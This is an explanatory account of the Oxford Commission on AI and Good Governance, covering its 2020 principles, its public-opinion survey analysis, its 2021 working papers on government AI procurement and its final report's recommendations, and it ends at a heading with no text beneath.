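# The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, 2020–2021: its reports, its end and its influence

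## The launch in 2020: the pandemic, the four principles and a survey of public opinion

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG) was a panel of ten academics, former diplomats, technology executives and lawyers that advised governments on buying and using artificial intelligence in public services. The Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet's social effects, convened it in July 2020. The commissioners finished their planned term of about eighteen months and issued a final report in December 2021. A later law can resemble their advice without being based on it, so showing that they influenced a government requires further evidence, such as a citation, an acknowledgement or a documented contact.

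The commission studied public-service AI, meaning machine learning (software that finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases) and other automated systems that public bodies use to run services or make decisions about people. Its secretary, Lisa-Maria Neudert, and its chair, Philip Howard, who directed the institute, wrote its first paper, *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (2020). The paper listed fourteen fields in which governments used AI or might use it. Some of the tasks were clerical, such as booking appointments or answering questions by chatbot. Others, such as sentencing, asylum and welfare decisions, affected people's liberty or income. The list mixes existing and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common any of them was in 2020.

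### Why AI is hard for a government to buy

In procurement, a public body specifies what it needs, invites offers, chooses a supplier and manages the contract. This works tolerably well when officials can inspect the goods, but with AI they often cannot. Suppliers keep their algorithms proprietary, and even an official with full access to a machine-learning system may be unable to say why it rejected one applicant and accepted another. Neudert and Howard observed that many governments lack the specialist knowledge needed to judge such products. They thought local agencies were especially unsure of themselves and risked either buying unsuitable systems from consultancies and IT firms or building inadequate ones in-house.

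When a public body buys a bad system for parole, child welfare or social benefits, the errors fall on people who cannot go elsewhere, as a shop's customers could. Drawing on legal scholarship, Neudert and Howard wrote that these people may receive arbitrary decisions and have no adequate legal means of contesting them. An algorithm may also disadvantage groups that existing anti-discrimination law does not protect. When things go wrong, the system's opacity can make it impossible to hold anyone responsible under the existing rules.

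Neudert and Howard also expected the position of officials to change. In their account, authority had moved over the past century from the "street level" of local offices to the "system level" of central ones, and would move next to the "algorithm level". They thought managers might lose control over decisions they could no longer follow, or might gain power because somebody has to evaluate the automated system and keep it in check.

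COVID-19 left much less time to work this out. The commission's examples were contact tracing, in which an app records who has been near an infected person, and outbreak modelling, which forecasts the spread of the disease. Both require sensitive data and quick decisions. On its website, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance described a "rapid influx of AI solutions" whose suitability and legitimacy were hard to assess. In the launch announcement, the Oxford Internet Institute's *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020), Howard warned that the pandemic would "supercharge" the pressure for surveillance and data collection.

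Neudert and Howard also argued that the most advanced democracies had struggled to fit such tools to their laws and to public expectations, while governments less concerned with privacy had used AI against the virus "with some success". They named no such government and cited no study for the comparison, so it is better read as an impression than as a finding. They faulted governments for missing opportunities by moving slowly, but they also wanted AI integrated with care, which takes time. At the end of the paper they asked how a public body should manage both in an emergency, but they did not answer the question.

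### Mandate, members and money

The commission's mandate ran for eighteen months from its launch on 28 July 2020. The commissioners were to study how democracies procure and implement AI, identify good practice in weighing its risks and benefits, and recommend specific steps to governments. Neudert and Howard added a "rapid response" capacity for officials who needed help at politically sensitive moments. The commission used the conventional methods of briefings, calls and interviews with experts to produce some papers on particular jurisdictions and one general paper.

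The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance had ten commissioners when it published its final report, *AI in the Public Service* (2021). Five were academics: Howard; Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton; Yuichiro Anzai of Keio University, who chaired the Japanese government's council on AI strategy; Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies race and gender in digital media; and Weixing Shen, dean of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tom Fletcher and Julian King had both been British ambassadors, and King had later served as European Commissioner for the Security Union. Joanna Shields, a former UK minister for internet safety, ran the company BenevolentAI. Howard Rosen was a solicitor in international commercial law. Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics. She presumably joined after the launch, because she was not among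 the nine commissioners the institute announced then.

The panel was strong in diplomacy, law and the criticism of algorithms. Oddly, it had no serving procurement official, although procurement was its central topic. None of the ten biographies mentions a post in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations funded the work at first. By December 2021 the commissioners were also thanking the Adessium Foundation, Civitates and Luminate. All five are philanthropic funders rather than governments or technology companies, though two of the commissioners worked for technology companies.

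### The four principles

Neudert and Howard organised their paper around four principles, each of which starts from something that goes wrong.

**Inclusive design.** AI systems reproduce the faults in their data, whether the data under-represent a group or accurately record past injustice. The paper's example is an algorithm for setting credit limits that discriminates against women because lenders have historically favoured men. A public body should examine its data sets for gaps and bias and correct them where it can, and the public should be able to see how the system was designed. Neudert and Howard extended the principle to the people who build the systems, pointing to the dominance of a few US-centred companies whose leadership is mostly white and male. They conceded that guidelines against bias already existed and that developers rarely followed them closely. They left for later the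 questions of what policy could do about that, how it should govern the mixing of public and private data, and how to bring more voices into design.

They did not address the problem that a government buying a finished product may never see the data behind it. Much of the first principle then depends on what the government can demand in the contract, which the second principle covers.

**Informed procurement.** Neudert and Howard wrote that an agency should not buy a system without "a full understanding" of where the data came from, what the model produces and how the supplier is governed. The agency should also establish that the product is lawful and ethical and that it addresses the problem at hand. A few lines later, however, they explained that algorithms are frequently proprietary, due diligence on them is extremely difficult and many governments lack the expertise. Taken literally,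 the rule would stop a great many purchases, and they proposed no lesser standard for agencies that cannot meet it. Instead, they asked how to give administrations the tools and skills to evaluate systems, which rules would enforce good behaviour by suppliers, and how procurement could encourage firms to build systems suited to public purposes.

**Purposeful implementation.** After buying an AI system, an agency has to assign staff, train them, connect the new software to the old and decide how much weight to give its output. In 2020 governments were already using AI to vet job applications and to rank emergency calls by urgency, often with a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system and steps in when its results look unreliable. Neudert and Howard found little guidance on when a system may act alone, or on what should happen when the official and the machine disagree. They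 also found little evidence comparing the effects of automated and human decisions. The lack of evidence is the more serious gap, because without such a comparison an agency cannot know whether the human in the loop improves decisions or merely approves them. It is also an open question how people and machines should share a decision, and which policy problems suit AI at all.

Under the principle of **persistent accountability**, an agency should keep evaluating a system after installing it, both for unexpected harm and for new uses. Neudert and Howard suggested that anyone who operates the tool should understand its basic functions, and that government technologists should understand it more deeply. Suppliers should disclose major updates, bug fixes and security breaches, and make their systems open to audit. Possible means of accountability included process logs, external audits, open-source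 code and peer review. Neudert and Howard left open which transparency rules to impose and how to measure a system's social impact.

An example came within weeks. In August 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, caused an uproar with the algorithm it used to award A-level grades after the pandemic had cancelled the exams. King raised the case in an interview for the Portulans Institute's *Better Governance for Disruptive Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to an analysis his interviewer cited, from the Ada Lovelace Institute (which Hall chaired), Ofqual had developed the system mostly in the open and with some accountability, but its accuracy was poor and the public was already suspicious of algorithms. The case supports the principle's emphasis on testing outcomes, since openness alone did not make the grades accurate.

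Much of the paper consists of questions, with thirteen at the ends of the four sections on principles and three more at the end of the conclusion. Neudert and Howard called it a "thinkpiece" and an agenda for the commission. The agenda is sensible, and the working papers of 2021 took up several of its items. An official writing a tender in the autumn of 2020 would have found a good checklist of concerns in the paper but few instructions.

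### The World Risk Poll and what it can support

The commission's second paper, *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), analysed public opinion using answers from 154,195 people in 142 countries. The answers came from the 2019 World Risk Poll, which the polling company Gallup conducted for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The paper dates the fieldwork from 8 May 2019 to 17 January 2020, although the foundation's tables show that interviews in Russia and Jamaica continued into February.

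Interviewers asked whether each of three things would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years", according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025). The first was genetically modified food, the second was nuclear power, and the third was "Machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence".

In North America, 47% expected AI to be mostly harmful and 41% mostly helpful. The figures were 43% and 38% in Europe, 49% and 26% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 11% and 59% in East Asia. Among business and government executives, 47% expected AI to be mostly helpful, compared with 35% of construction and manufacturing workers. Neudert and colleagues concluded that public agencies in many countries would struggle to convince citizens that machine learning was worth the investment.

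How precise are such numbers? For a share P in a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/n).

The margin of error is widest when P is one half. With 1,000 respondents, the usual national sample in this poll, 0.25/1,000 is 0.00025. The square root of that is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. In its methodology appendix, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) corrects for the weighting of answers with a "design effect", which was 1.59 for the 1,014 American interviews. Multiplying the margin by the square root of 1.59 raises it to 3.9 points.

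The lead of one answer over another is even less certain, because both shares can be off at once. For two answers with shares p and q, the term under the root becomes (p + q − (p − q)²)/n. If the North American shares came from a sample like the American one, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points after the same correction. The reported gap is 6 points, so North Americans may well have been evenly split. The gaps in Latin America and East Asia, 23 and 48 points, are far too wide for this to matter.

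In rich countries, low response rates are a bigger concern than sampling error. The median response rate was 6% in Northern America and 7% in Northern and Western Europe, against 80% in Central and Western Africa. Gallup weighted the answers by age and gender, and by education or social status where it had reliable figures. Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that response rates in many of the countries surveyed by telephone are comparable to those of other pollsters. But weighting cannot correct the results if people who agree to a phone interview feel differently about machines from similar people who refuse.

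The larger problem is that Neudert and colleagues drew a conclusion about public services from these answers, although nobody had asked the respondents about government. Someone could answer "mostly harm" because they expect robots to take factory jobs over twenty years, and still welcome a quicker tax refund. Others could dread an automated benefits office even though they expect AI to enrich the country. The interviews also took place before the pandemic had spread across the world, so they cannot show how people judged the contact-tracing apps and outbreak models that the commission had used to explain its urgency. Neudert and colleagues acknowledged that the poll had few questions on technology and that more detailed research was necessary, but their conclusion about public agencies is still much firmer than that caveat allows.

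Worldwide, 40% expected AI mostly to help and 30% expected it mostly to harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) reported that, in the same set of questions, 48% thought genetically modified food would do more harm than good, so by that standard AI was not especially feared.

In 2021, Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories a similar question. The table compares the results in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) with those of Neudert and colleagues. The foundation divided Europe into three regions and Africa into four, so the 2021 columns give the lowest and highest regional figures for those two continents.

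| Region | Harm 2019 (%) | Help 2019 (%) | Harm 2021 (%) | Help 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 47 | 41 | 34 | 33 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49 | 26 | 34 | 30 |
| Europe | 43 | 38 | 27–35 | 38–48 |
| Africa | 31 | 41 | 33–51 | 22–30 |
| East Asia | 11 | 59 | 13 | 57 |
| World | 30 | 40 | 28 | 39 |

Between 2019 and 2021, the share of North Americans who expected harm from AI fell, as did the share who expected benefit, probably largely because the interview changed. In 2021 the interviewers told people to say so if they had no opinion. Worldwide, 22% did, and only 2% answered "neither". Neudert and colleagues had no separate column for "no opinion" in 2019, so their "neither" column, at 12% to 21% depending on the region, probably includes those people. Among North Americans who expected either harm or benefit, the share expecting harm barely changed, from 53% in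 2019 to 51% in 2021.

The changes in Europe and Africa are harder to dismiss. In all three European regions, more people expected AI to harm than to help in 2019, but more expected it to help in 2021. All four African regions switched in the opposite direction. Some of the change may not reflect a shift in opinion, because the set of countries was different and a question about riding in a driverless car now came just before the one about AI. Either way, a regional pattern that can reverse in two years is a weak basis for predicting how citizens will receive a particular public service.

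The 2021 poll did ask about government, though about its use of personal data, not AI. Among internet users, 68% were very or somewhat worried that their government would use their personal information without permission. The share who were very worried was 43% among people without confidence in their national government and 31% among those with it; in the United States the figures were 46% and 17%. The words "without your permission" invite concern. Even so, the results suggest that people judge a public system partly by what they think of the government running it, which the 2019 question could not have detected. Lloyd's Register Foundation also found that in sixteen countries, including Norway, Denmark and Sweden, the share expecting harm from AI was at least ten points higher among people who had experienced discrimination. That finding fits the commission's emphasis on inclusive design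 better than anything in its own survey paper.

The foundation's question lists for 2023 and 2025 include no question on whether AI will help or harm. The series therefore ends before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the commission's chosen measure of opinion cannot be tracked into the years when governments began to buy such systems.

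## The 2021 working papers: what goes wrong when governments buy and use AI

In 2021 the commission turned from public opinion to how governments buy and run AI. It published two working papers in April, one on smart cities in Asia and one on British councils. A paper on Kenya followed in May, one on Europe's surveillance industry in November and one on technical standards in December. The evidence behind them is fairly thin. Only the first paper drew on new interviews, with officials at three agencies, and the other four rest on documents, earlier research and journalism. None of the five is about emergency purchasing, although the pandemic was much of the reason the commission saw its work as urgent. The closest they come is a short account of a thermal camera in Singapore.

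### Lessons from three Asian agencies

Government AI projects often fail. Ramizo (2021), in *Practical Lessons for Government AI Projects*, cited a survey in which nearly half of the government managers reported a failure rate of almost one third. To find out what helps projects succeed, he reviewed the literature on smart cities, where governments use data and algorithms to manage urban services such as traffic and lighting. He then questioned senior officials at Hong Kong's Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation and Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech); one agency answered by email. Ramizo chose agencies with a record of running such projects and did not interview suppliers or residents, so the interviews show how experienced buyers explain their own practice.

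He derived four types of project from the literature. They differ in resources and importance. Resources are money, staff who understand data and AI, and enough cohesion to keep a project going when the government changes. A project is important if its failure would derail a basic function of government or damage a critical national interest.

| Type | Resources | Importance | Example | Main danger |
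|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer | High | High | Songdo, a 600-hectare smart city on reclaimed land in South Korea | The government has spent too much to stop |
| Steward | High | Low | Hong Kong's release of city data to businesses | Core interests suffer for an uncertain gain |
| Aspirant | Low | High | New Clark City in the Philippines, a planned backup seat of government | Consultants and private funders gain too much control |
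| Adventurer | Low | Low | New Delhi street lights that dim automatically and monitor the air | The technology leaves the underlying problem alone |

South Korea intended Songdo to attract the Asian offices of foreign firms, and has funded it heavily since 2003 despite disappointing occupancy. Ramizo blamed this mainly on China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which drew foreign investment to China instead. If Ramizo is right, the case for Songdo was weakening before the heavy spending began, which makes the failure to reconsider look worse. The Philippine government, by contrast, lacked the money and expertise for New Clark City and looked to private funders for at least 60% of the cost.

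The typology can help officials anticipate trouble, but an agency that wants to protect a failing project can simply call it vital. Ramizo conceded that outsiders can hardly judge how important a project is, because only the government can decide that. Some of the examples also have little to do with AI. Hong Kong was publishing data, and a street lamp can dim itself with quite simple electronics.

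The advice on purchasing is more useful. Suppose a city is considering software to control its traffic lights. Its officials should first ask whether they need AI. Jakarta, for instance, wanted to predict flooding and chose free, open-source software that maps residents' tweets about high water, instead of expensive AI sensors. If the city still wants the traffic software, its own experts should study the feasibility, costs, benefits and risks, since outside advisers may not be objective. The city should then issue a tender with clear specifications, open to small firms, and hold the winner to the quality it offered.

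The city then runs a pilot, perhaps at a few junctions, and shares the cost with the supplier. It goes ahead only if the pilot succeeds. The supplier delivers the rest in stages, and officials check the quality of each. After the launch, officials keep monitoring changes in people's lives, such as shorter journeys, as well as technical indicators. They keep the old system until the new one has proved reliable. The Malaysian agency introduces replacements piece by piece for this reason.

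Lock-in, or dependence on one supplier's technology, starts with the contract. If the traffic software works only with the supplier's own equipment, the city cannot easily replace either. It may have to keep a poor product because changing supplier would cost too much, and the supplier can demand better terms at every renewal. Later checks also become much less effective, because an official who finds a fault at the third milestone cannot credibly threaten to leave. Ramizo therefore wanted contracts to require standard technologies, or systems that work with other firms' products. He also advised governments to hold their own data, combine their orders to win discounts and blacklist suppliers that break agreements.

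Aspirant projects face the greatest risk of lock-in because they lack experts who would notice a bad contract clause, yet much of the advice assumes they have such experts. Malaysia increased its pool of data scientists from fewer than 100 in 2014 to about 14,000 in 2020, according to its agency, but officials who are about to buy a system cannot wait six years. For agencies with few resources, Ramizo's most practical suggestion is to look for a cheaper solution without AI.

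He also warned that projects can collapse when a senior supporter leaves office. He advised governments to win several senior supporters, budget for maintenance and decide in advance when to abandon a failing project.

Singapore's thermal camera is an example of what in-house skill can achieve. During the pandemic, GovTech took a depth-sensing camera from one company and a thermal chip from another, connected them with a circuit board and 3D-printed the remaining parts. Its engineers used deep learning, a form of machine learning, to add the capabilities they wanted. Building a product this way avoids licence fees and leaves the government with the intellectual property. Ramizo reported neither the camera's cost nor its accuracy, so the example is evidence of little besides speed.

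His last lesson, on data and security, was that governments should anonymise and encrypt personal data and make suppliers justify whatever data they collect. But he thought it "may not necessarily be productive" to demand to see suppliers' algorithms. Neudert and Howard had been stricter in July 2020, wanting suppliers to make proprietary systems transparent enough to audit. Ramizo based his view on his interview with GovTech, whose specialists can probably judge a product in other ways. He also wanted governments to answer the public's questions about how an AI system works, which seems hard to do reliably without knowing what the algorithm does.

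### British councils and the housing-inspection model

Like Ramizo's aspirants, British councils have important services to run and little money to spare. Central government began cutting their grants in 2010, and some councils hoped that automation would make up part of the loss. In *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, Vogl (2021) reviewed academic studies, reports and journalism on what happened when councils tried this. Many of his sources quote council staff.

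Councils' spending through the Digital Marketplace, the government's online shop for technology services, rose from £1.3 million in 2012/13 to £143.6 million in 2019/20. The share going to small and medium-sized firms fell from 67% in 2013/14 to 39% in 2019/20, while large companies' share rose from 25% to 58%. Vogl feared that councils would repeat the experience of central government, which had outsourced its IT expertise and then struggled to oversee its suppliers. He cited a finding by Nesta, a British innovation charity, that a public body which outsources a service may lose access to its own data or have to pay extra for it, which is another form of lock-in.

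The figures are weaker evidence of concentration than they look. Small firms' sales rose about tenfold between 2013/14 and 2019/20, from roughly £5.6 million to £56 million, while large firms' sales rose about fortyfold. The comparison also starts from a peak in the small firms' share, which had been only 47% in 2012/13. The totals cover many kinds of technology besides AI and omit contracts that councils signed elsewhere.

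The share of councils using AI is also uncertain. Vogl put it at a fifth to a quarter in 2020, based partly on freedom-of-information requests that Cardiff University researchers had sent to 423 local authorities. He called the estimate "by no means definitive". Two *Guardian* articles he cited in support have higher figures in their headlines, "one in three" and "nearly half". The figure depends heavily on the definition, since some of his sources counted AI and others counted data analytics or any automated decision system.

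Vogl identified three challenges and three enablers (conditions that help a project succeed), and made a recommendation on each.

| Factor | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Challenge: poor data | Set minimum mandatory data standards and fund data cleaning |
| Challenge: vague problems | Require a common process for defining problems and evaluating projects |
| Challenge: suppliers who don't know the area | Put an enforceable supplier standard into procurement rules, with flexible contracts |
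| Enabler: in-house capacity | Give councils dedicated resources to buy and build AI competently |
| Enabler: collaboration | Create a formal mechanism covering all councils |
| Enabler: transparency | List all councils' IT projects on one platform |

A housing project in London involved several of these factors. Councils inspect houses in multiple occupation, which are rented homes shared by people from more than one household, but they do not know where all of these houses are. In a London Office of Data Analytics pilot, boroughs tried to predict which properties needed inspecting.

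The model had to find characteristics that distinguished properties known to be in multiple occupation from properties known not to be. The boroughs could not supply adequate data on either group. One borough knew of only about thirty houses in multiple occupation, too few to train a model, and the project had not collected data on the second group. Many records lacked a unique property number, so staff had to match inconsistent addresses across separate systems. Information on private renting was missing, and commercial data on features such as building height came in an incompatible format.

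The supplier's model disappointed the council staff. A data scientist on the project said the company, "through no fault of their own", did not know the borough well enough. Data scientists at one of the participating councils then built their own version. They asked housing staff which variables mattered, and which properties belonged in the training set (the examples the model learns from) and the test set (those used to check it). This model did much better. Inspectors combined its predictions with their own knowledge and with calls from residents and councillors.

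Vogl treated this as evidence for in-house capacity, but it supports involving local staff more strongly than it supports doing without a supplier. The second team knew what had gone wrong the first time and used different data and variables. A supplier with the same access to housing staff might have done as well. Vogl also gave no figures for the improvement, such as how many more houses the inspectors found.

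More data does not always help either. Researchers at What Works for Children's Social Care, an independent research organisation, had little success predicting which children's cases would return or become more serious. They considered pooling records from several councils, but found that social workers in different places interpreted the same categories differently, so the extra records would bring in "noise as well as signal".

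Setting a clear objective is easier. Manchester built a database to identify "troubled families" for a government programme that paid by results, which gave the council a simple first measure of success. But a clear target can be too narrow, since a council can identify a family without helping it.

Vogl's review also includes a chatbot for planning applications, which seemed able to discuss anything but followed a workflow that staff had coded by hand. Thirteen councils later studied chatbots together and chose waste and recycling as the best place to start, because residents ask many simple questions about it and the service varies little between areas. Another council built its own analytical tools because it did not want a "black box" that nobody could explain to the public. Its staff evidently cared more about being able to see the algorithm than Ramizo's interviewees in Singapore did.

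Most of the six recommendations need action or money from central government. Vogl did not estimate what they would cost, which is a serious omission because he blamed many of the difficulties on a decade of cuts.

### Kenya, surveillance exports and European standards

Ramizo and Vogl mostly asked how a government can get a system that works, while Nyabola (2021), in *Old Cracks, New Tech*, asked what happens if a state that many citizens have reason to distrust gets one. She analysed Kenyan policy documents and other public information, in particular a 2019 government task force report on AI and blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records that are hard to alter. The task force thought these technologies could reduce corruption, and proposed suspending some laws so that firms could experiment.

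By 2021 the government had begun to carry out only one of its recommendations, a single identity database known as the Huduma Number. Officials set out to collect biometric data from every resident over the age of six and threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Members of minority groups, whom the existing identity system discriminated against, went to court. The litigation forced the government to suspend the scheme and hastily pass a data protection law. Nyabola concluded that AI risks deepening divisions in a fragmented society, particularly where it affects political and social rights. She was more optimistic about industrial uses, such as getting farm produce to market.

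The database was a foundation for AI rather than an AI system, so the case shows how the Kenyan state collected data but not how an algorithm treated people. Nyabola acknowledged that she was examining the possible impact of policy, because there were no significant public projects to evaluate. The Commission nevertheless described her paper as an evaluation of the policy's success. Her recommendations suit the early stage Kenya had reached. She called for a study of the political effects of AI, a review of existing uses, legal research on applying the new data law to AI, and training so that Kenyans could judge proposals for themselves.

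Other governments buy surveillance technology from Europe. In *Surveillance as a Service*, Au (2021) studied companies that sell governments surveillance software with updates, maintenance and technical support. She used news reports, leaked documents, company materials and investigations by campaign groups, and warned that her cases were not necessarily representative. The cases fall into three groups: facial recognition, speech recognition, and the analysis and shaping of behaviour.

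The French company Nexa Technologies, formerly Amesys, sold Eagle, a system for intercepting communications. Its basic filters followed rules that people updated by hand. Optional modules could transcribe calls automatically and pick out a suspect's voice from a nation's telephone traffic, which human listeners could never do on that scale. Two human-rights organisations filed complaints alleging that the company's sales had contributed to abuses in the Middle East and North Africa.

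Au's main finding was that the EU's draft AI law restricted some kinds of surveillance within the EU but, without matching export rules, would still let a European company sell a prohibited system abroad and test it on people there. She recommended bans or moratoriums on the most harmful products, scrutiny of effects outside the EU, proportionate penalties, and official oversight that does not rely on journalists and campaigners to discover abuses. Her argument about exports is persuasive, but her category of behavioural analysis is too loose. It includes both Cambridge Analytica, which misused data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles, and a British team that tested messages reminding people on bail to attend court. Her study left out COVID-19 surveillance, including the contact-tracing systems that had worried the commission in 2020.

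The same draft law was the subject of the last paper. McFadden, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence*, carried out a desk study of its reliance on technical standards. The draft imposed general duties on the makers of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for benefits. A maker had to manage risks, use good data and provide for human oversight, for example. Harmonised standards would turn such duties into technical specifications, in the following steps:

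1. The European Commission drafts a request for a standard, consults interested parties and puts the draft to a vote of member states.
2. One or more of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write the standard.
3. The European Commission checks it against the request and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A maker that follows the published standard gains a legal presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. In some cases it can then assess its own product without an outside examiner.

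Makers may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but the presumption gives them a strong reason to follow it. If no adequate standard exists, the European Commission can write "common specifications" with member states' approval. These carry the same presumption, and a maker that departs from them must show that its own solution is equivalent.

Such a presumption would be valuable to a public buyer that cannot inspect an algorithm, but it would not show that a product suits a particular borough. It also depends on somebody writing good standards in time. McFadden and colleagues counted only nine AI standards published by the main European and international bodies in 2019 and 2020 combined. A standard usually takes about three years to develop. The engineers who write standards mostly work for companies with a stake in the result, and experts on fundamental rights rarely take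 part. When the European Commission consulted on reforming the system in 2021, it received 138 responses, none from a human-rights organisation.

Later writers shared the concern about rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, pointed out that nobody had previously used harmonised standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, said that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

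McFadden and colleagues made seven recommendations. They wanted more resources for the standards bodies, a real role for rights experts, a possible fast track for standards, training for newcomers, and tools for checking compliance. They also wanted a balance between European values and global compatibility, and for small firms and civil-society groups to pool their efforts. The fast track conflicts with wider participation, because newcomers need time to learn the procedures and consensus takes longer when more people are involved. McFadden and colleagues recognised that haste could lower the quality of standards, and suggested that the European bodies start with a few general standards, on matters such as data exchange and transparency, before writing standards for particular sectors.

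## The final report of December 2021 and how the commission ended

The commissioners published their final report, *AI in the Public Service: From Principles to Practice*, on 13 December 2021. It is nineteen pages long, and all seven of its references are to the commission's own papers. The commission presented it as a "succinct statement of our deliberations and consultations", not as a review of the literature. Readers therefore have to work out which recommendations follow from the research and which rest mainly on the commissioners' discussions.

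The commissioners asked who should guide governments on public-service AI, how officials could gain the skills to handle it, and how the public could come to trust it. They answered each question with a two-part recommendation, and added education campaigns to the third recommendation.

| Recommendation | Proposal | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International guidance | A scientific body for research on public-service AI | Deliberation, with some support from the paper on standards |
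| | An arbitral body for disputes | Deliberation |
| 2. National capacity | Officials able to help design, buy, run and check AI systems | The papers on Asian agencies and British councils |
| | Toolkits for officials who supervise such systems | The same papers, less directly |
| 3. Public trust | Open disclosure of how governments use AI | The paper on British councils |
| | An agency that certifies systems and keeps rechecking them | Deliberation, with some support from the paper on standards |
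| | Public education campaigns | The opinion survey, which tested no campaign |

The final report repeated the four principles but changed some of their labels in one chapter. In 2020 Neudert and Howard had called for informed procurement and purposeful implementation. In the chapter on principles, the commissioners wrote that procurement must be "transparent" and implementation "informed". They gave no reason for the change and kept the original wording in the summary and the chapter on recommendations, so it may have been an editing mistake.

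The text under the labels also changed. Neudert and Howard had wanted agencies to understand a system fully before buying it, which few could do. The commissioners asked agencies to assess its risks and benefits, which is more realistic. But purposeful implementation had included asking which policy problems suit AI, and the new version covers only staff training. The revised list leaves out Ramizo's advice to ask first whether a project needs AI.

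### What national governments should do

The second recommendation has the best evidence behind it, since Ramizo and Vogl had both described public bodies that knew less than their suppliers. The commissioners wanted governments to train officials in every stage from design to accountability. Because training takes time and money, they suggested interim toolkits with best practices and "simple decision matrices", which are tables for comparing options against set criteria. A central store of knowledge would let departments learn from each other.

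The commissioners thought public agencies should lead the regulation of design, procurement and implementation, and third parties should handle accountability and certification under public guidelines. Outside auditors are more independent than an agency's own staff, but an agency that cannot judge a supplier may also be unable to judge an auditor.

They did not estimate the cost of any of this or say who would write the toolkits. The commission's list of outputs includes no toolkits, although Ramizo's purchasing advice would have made a good first draft of one.

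Disclosure is the most practical part of the third recommendation. Governments could begin with notices on their web pages, central databases, and public lists of AI suppliers and of systems built in-house. Vogl had already proposed a single platform for councils' IT projects, and his trouble finding out how many councils used AI is a good argument for one. A government can start such a register without an international agreement, although the commissioners also hoped the scientific body would eventually run a worldwide database.

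Certification would be much harder. The commissioners proposed a global system that would assess safety and quality and keep a public record of government uses that fell short. They cited existing audits of financial trading software, video gambling machines and data processing as evidence that certification need not discourage innovation. The comparison with gambling machines is not very reassuring, because an examiner can test whether a machine pays out at the stated odds, but the accuracy of a benefits model depends partly on the population to which an agency applies it. A certificate earned in one country may therefore mean little in another.

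The commissioners also did not settle who would issue the certificates. They formally recommended a "multisector agency", but in the accompanying text they suggested that the scientific body might devise the scheme, and that a standards agency or an industry-based agency might be better placed to run it.

The campaigns would have substantial budgets, advertise across several media and "highlight benevolent uses of AI" in familiar areas such as early diagnosis and traffic management. The commissioners added that trust is desirable only when the systems deserve it, and that campaigns should take account of valid concerns. But a government advertising its own AI has an obvious interest in making it look good, and the commissioners cited no evidence that such a campaign would change anyone's mind.

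### The scientific body

The commissioners modelled the scientific body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments. Computer scientists and social scientists would together review research on AI systems and ways of auditing them. They would then identify points of agreement on how inclusive design is, how well procurement works, how implementation is going, and how the systems affect the public. Their findings would feed into standards, certification and toolkits. The commissioners expected the body to be most valuable to governments without their own community of engineers and social researchers.

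The commissioners also wanted the body to evaluate "the policy routes taken by member states", which goes beyond the IPCC's work of assessing evidence. Governments may be reluctant to join a body that publicly rates their performance, and the commissioners did not explain how it would stay independent of its members or who would pay for it. They acknowledged that research fields can "calcify", but thought scholars knew enough about encouraging diversity and creativity to prevent this.

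McFadden and colleagues had found a shortage of people and money for writing AI standards, which supports the case for more coordinated research but doesn't establish that the world needed a new organisation. Several organisations were already working on AI, including UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum that grew out of the G7. The commissioners replied that none of them treated AI in public services as its central mission. They also called the Global Partnership "fairly exclusive", with too few members from poorer countries and no involvement from China.

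### How the arbitral body would work

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private panel's decision instead of going to court. None of the five working papers of 2021 had recommended such a tribunal, and the commissioners said its main features came from their own discussions. They argued that many countries offer no legal route for challenging public-service AI, that disputes often cross borders, and that most national arbitral courts lack technical expertise. They also thought legislation was too slow to keep up.

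A dispute would go through these steps:

1. **Consent.** The government and the supplier opt in, through a clause in their contract or a general declaration.
2. **Immunity.** The government waives its sovereign immunity, a state's protection against lawsuits, and agrees to follow the decisions "within the boundaries of national laws".
3. **Hearing.** A diverse panel of judges sits in a stable, politically neutral country. A secretariat gathers the evidence, and outsiders may submit information, as they can in some national courts.
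4. **Decision.** The judges quickly apply standards that the scientific body would presumably have suggested. Their rulings become precedents for later cases. The arbitral body could also offer mediation.
5. **Finality.** Private parties agree not to seek a different outcome from another body.
6. **Enforcement.** The winner can ask national courts to enforce the decision under the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty on foreign arbitral awards. The commissioners counted 168 countries as parties to it.

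The money would ideally come from both government and industry, with "appropriate firewalls" to protect the judges' independence. Those groups are also the most likely to appear before the judges repeatedly, whereas a person harmed by a system would probably appear once and contribute nothing to the budget.

The commissioners chose the Court of Arbitration for Sport as a model, praising its speed, technical skill and credibility. The court has advantages that would be hard to reproduce. Athletes usually have to accept its authority to compete, and sports federations can carry out its rulings themselves by banning or reinstating a player. Even so, a losing party can challenge its decisions on narrow grounds before Switzerland's highest court.

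### An invented case

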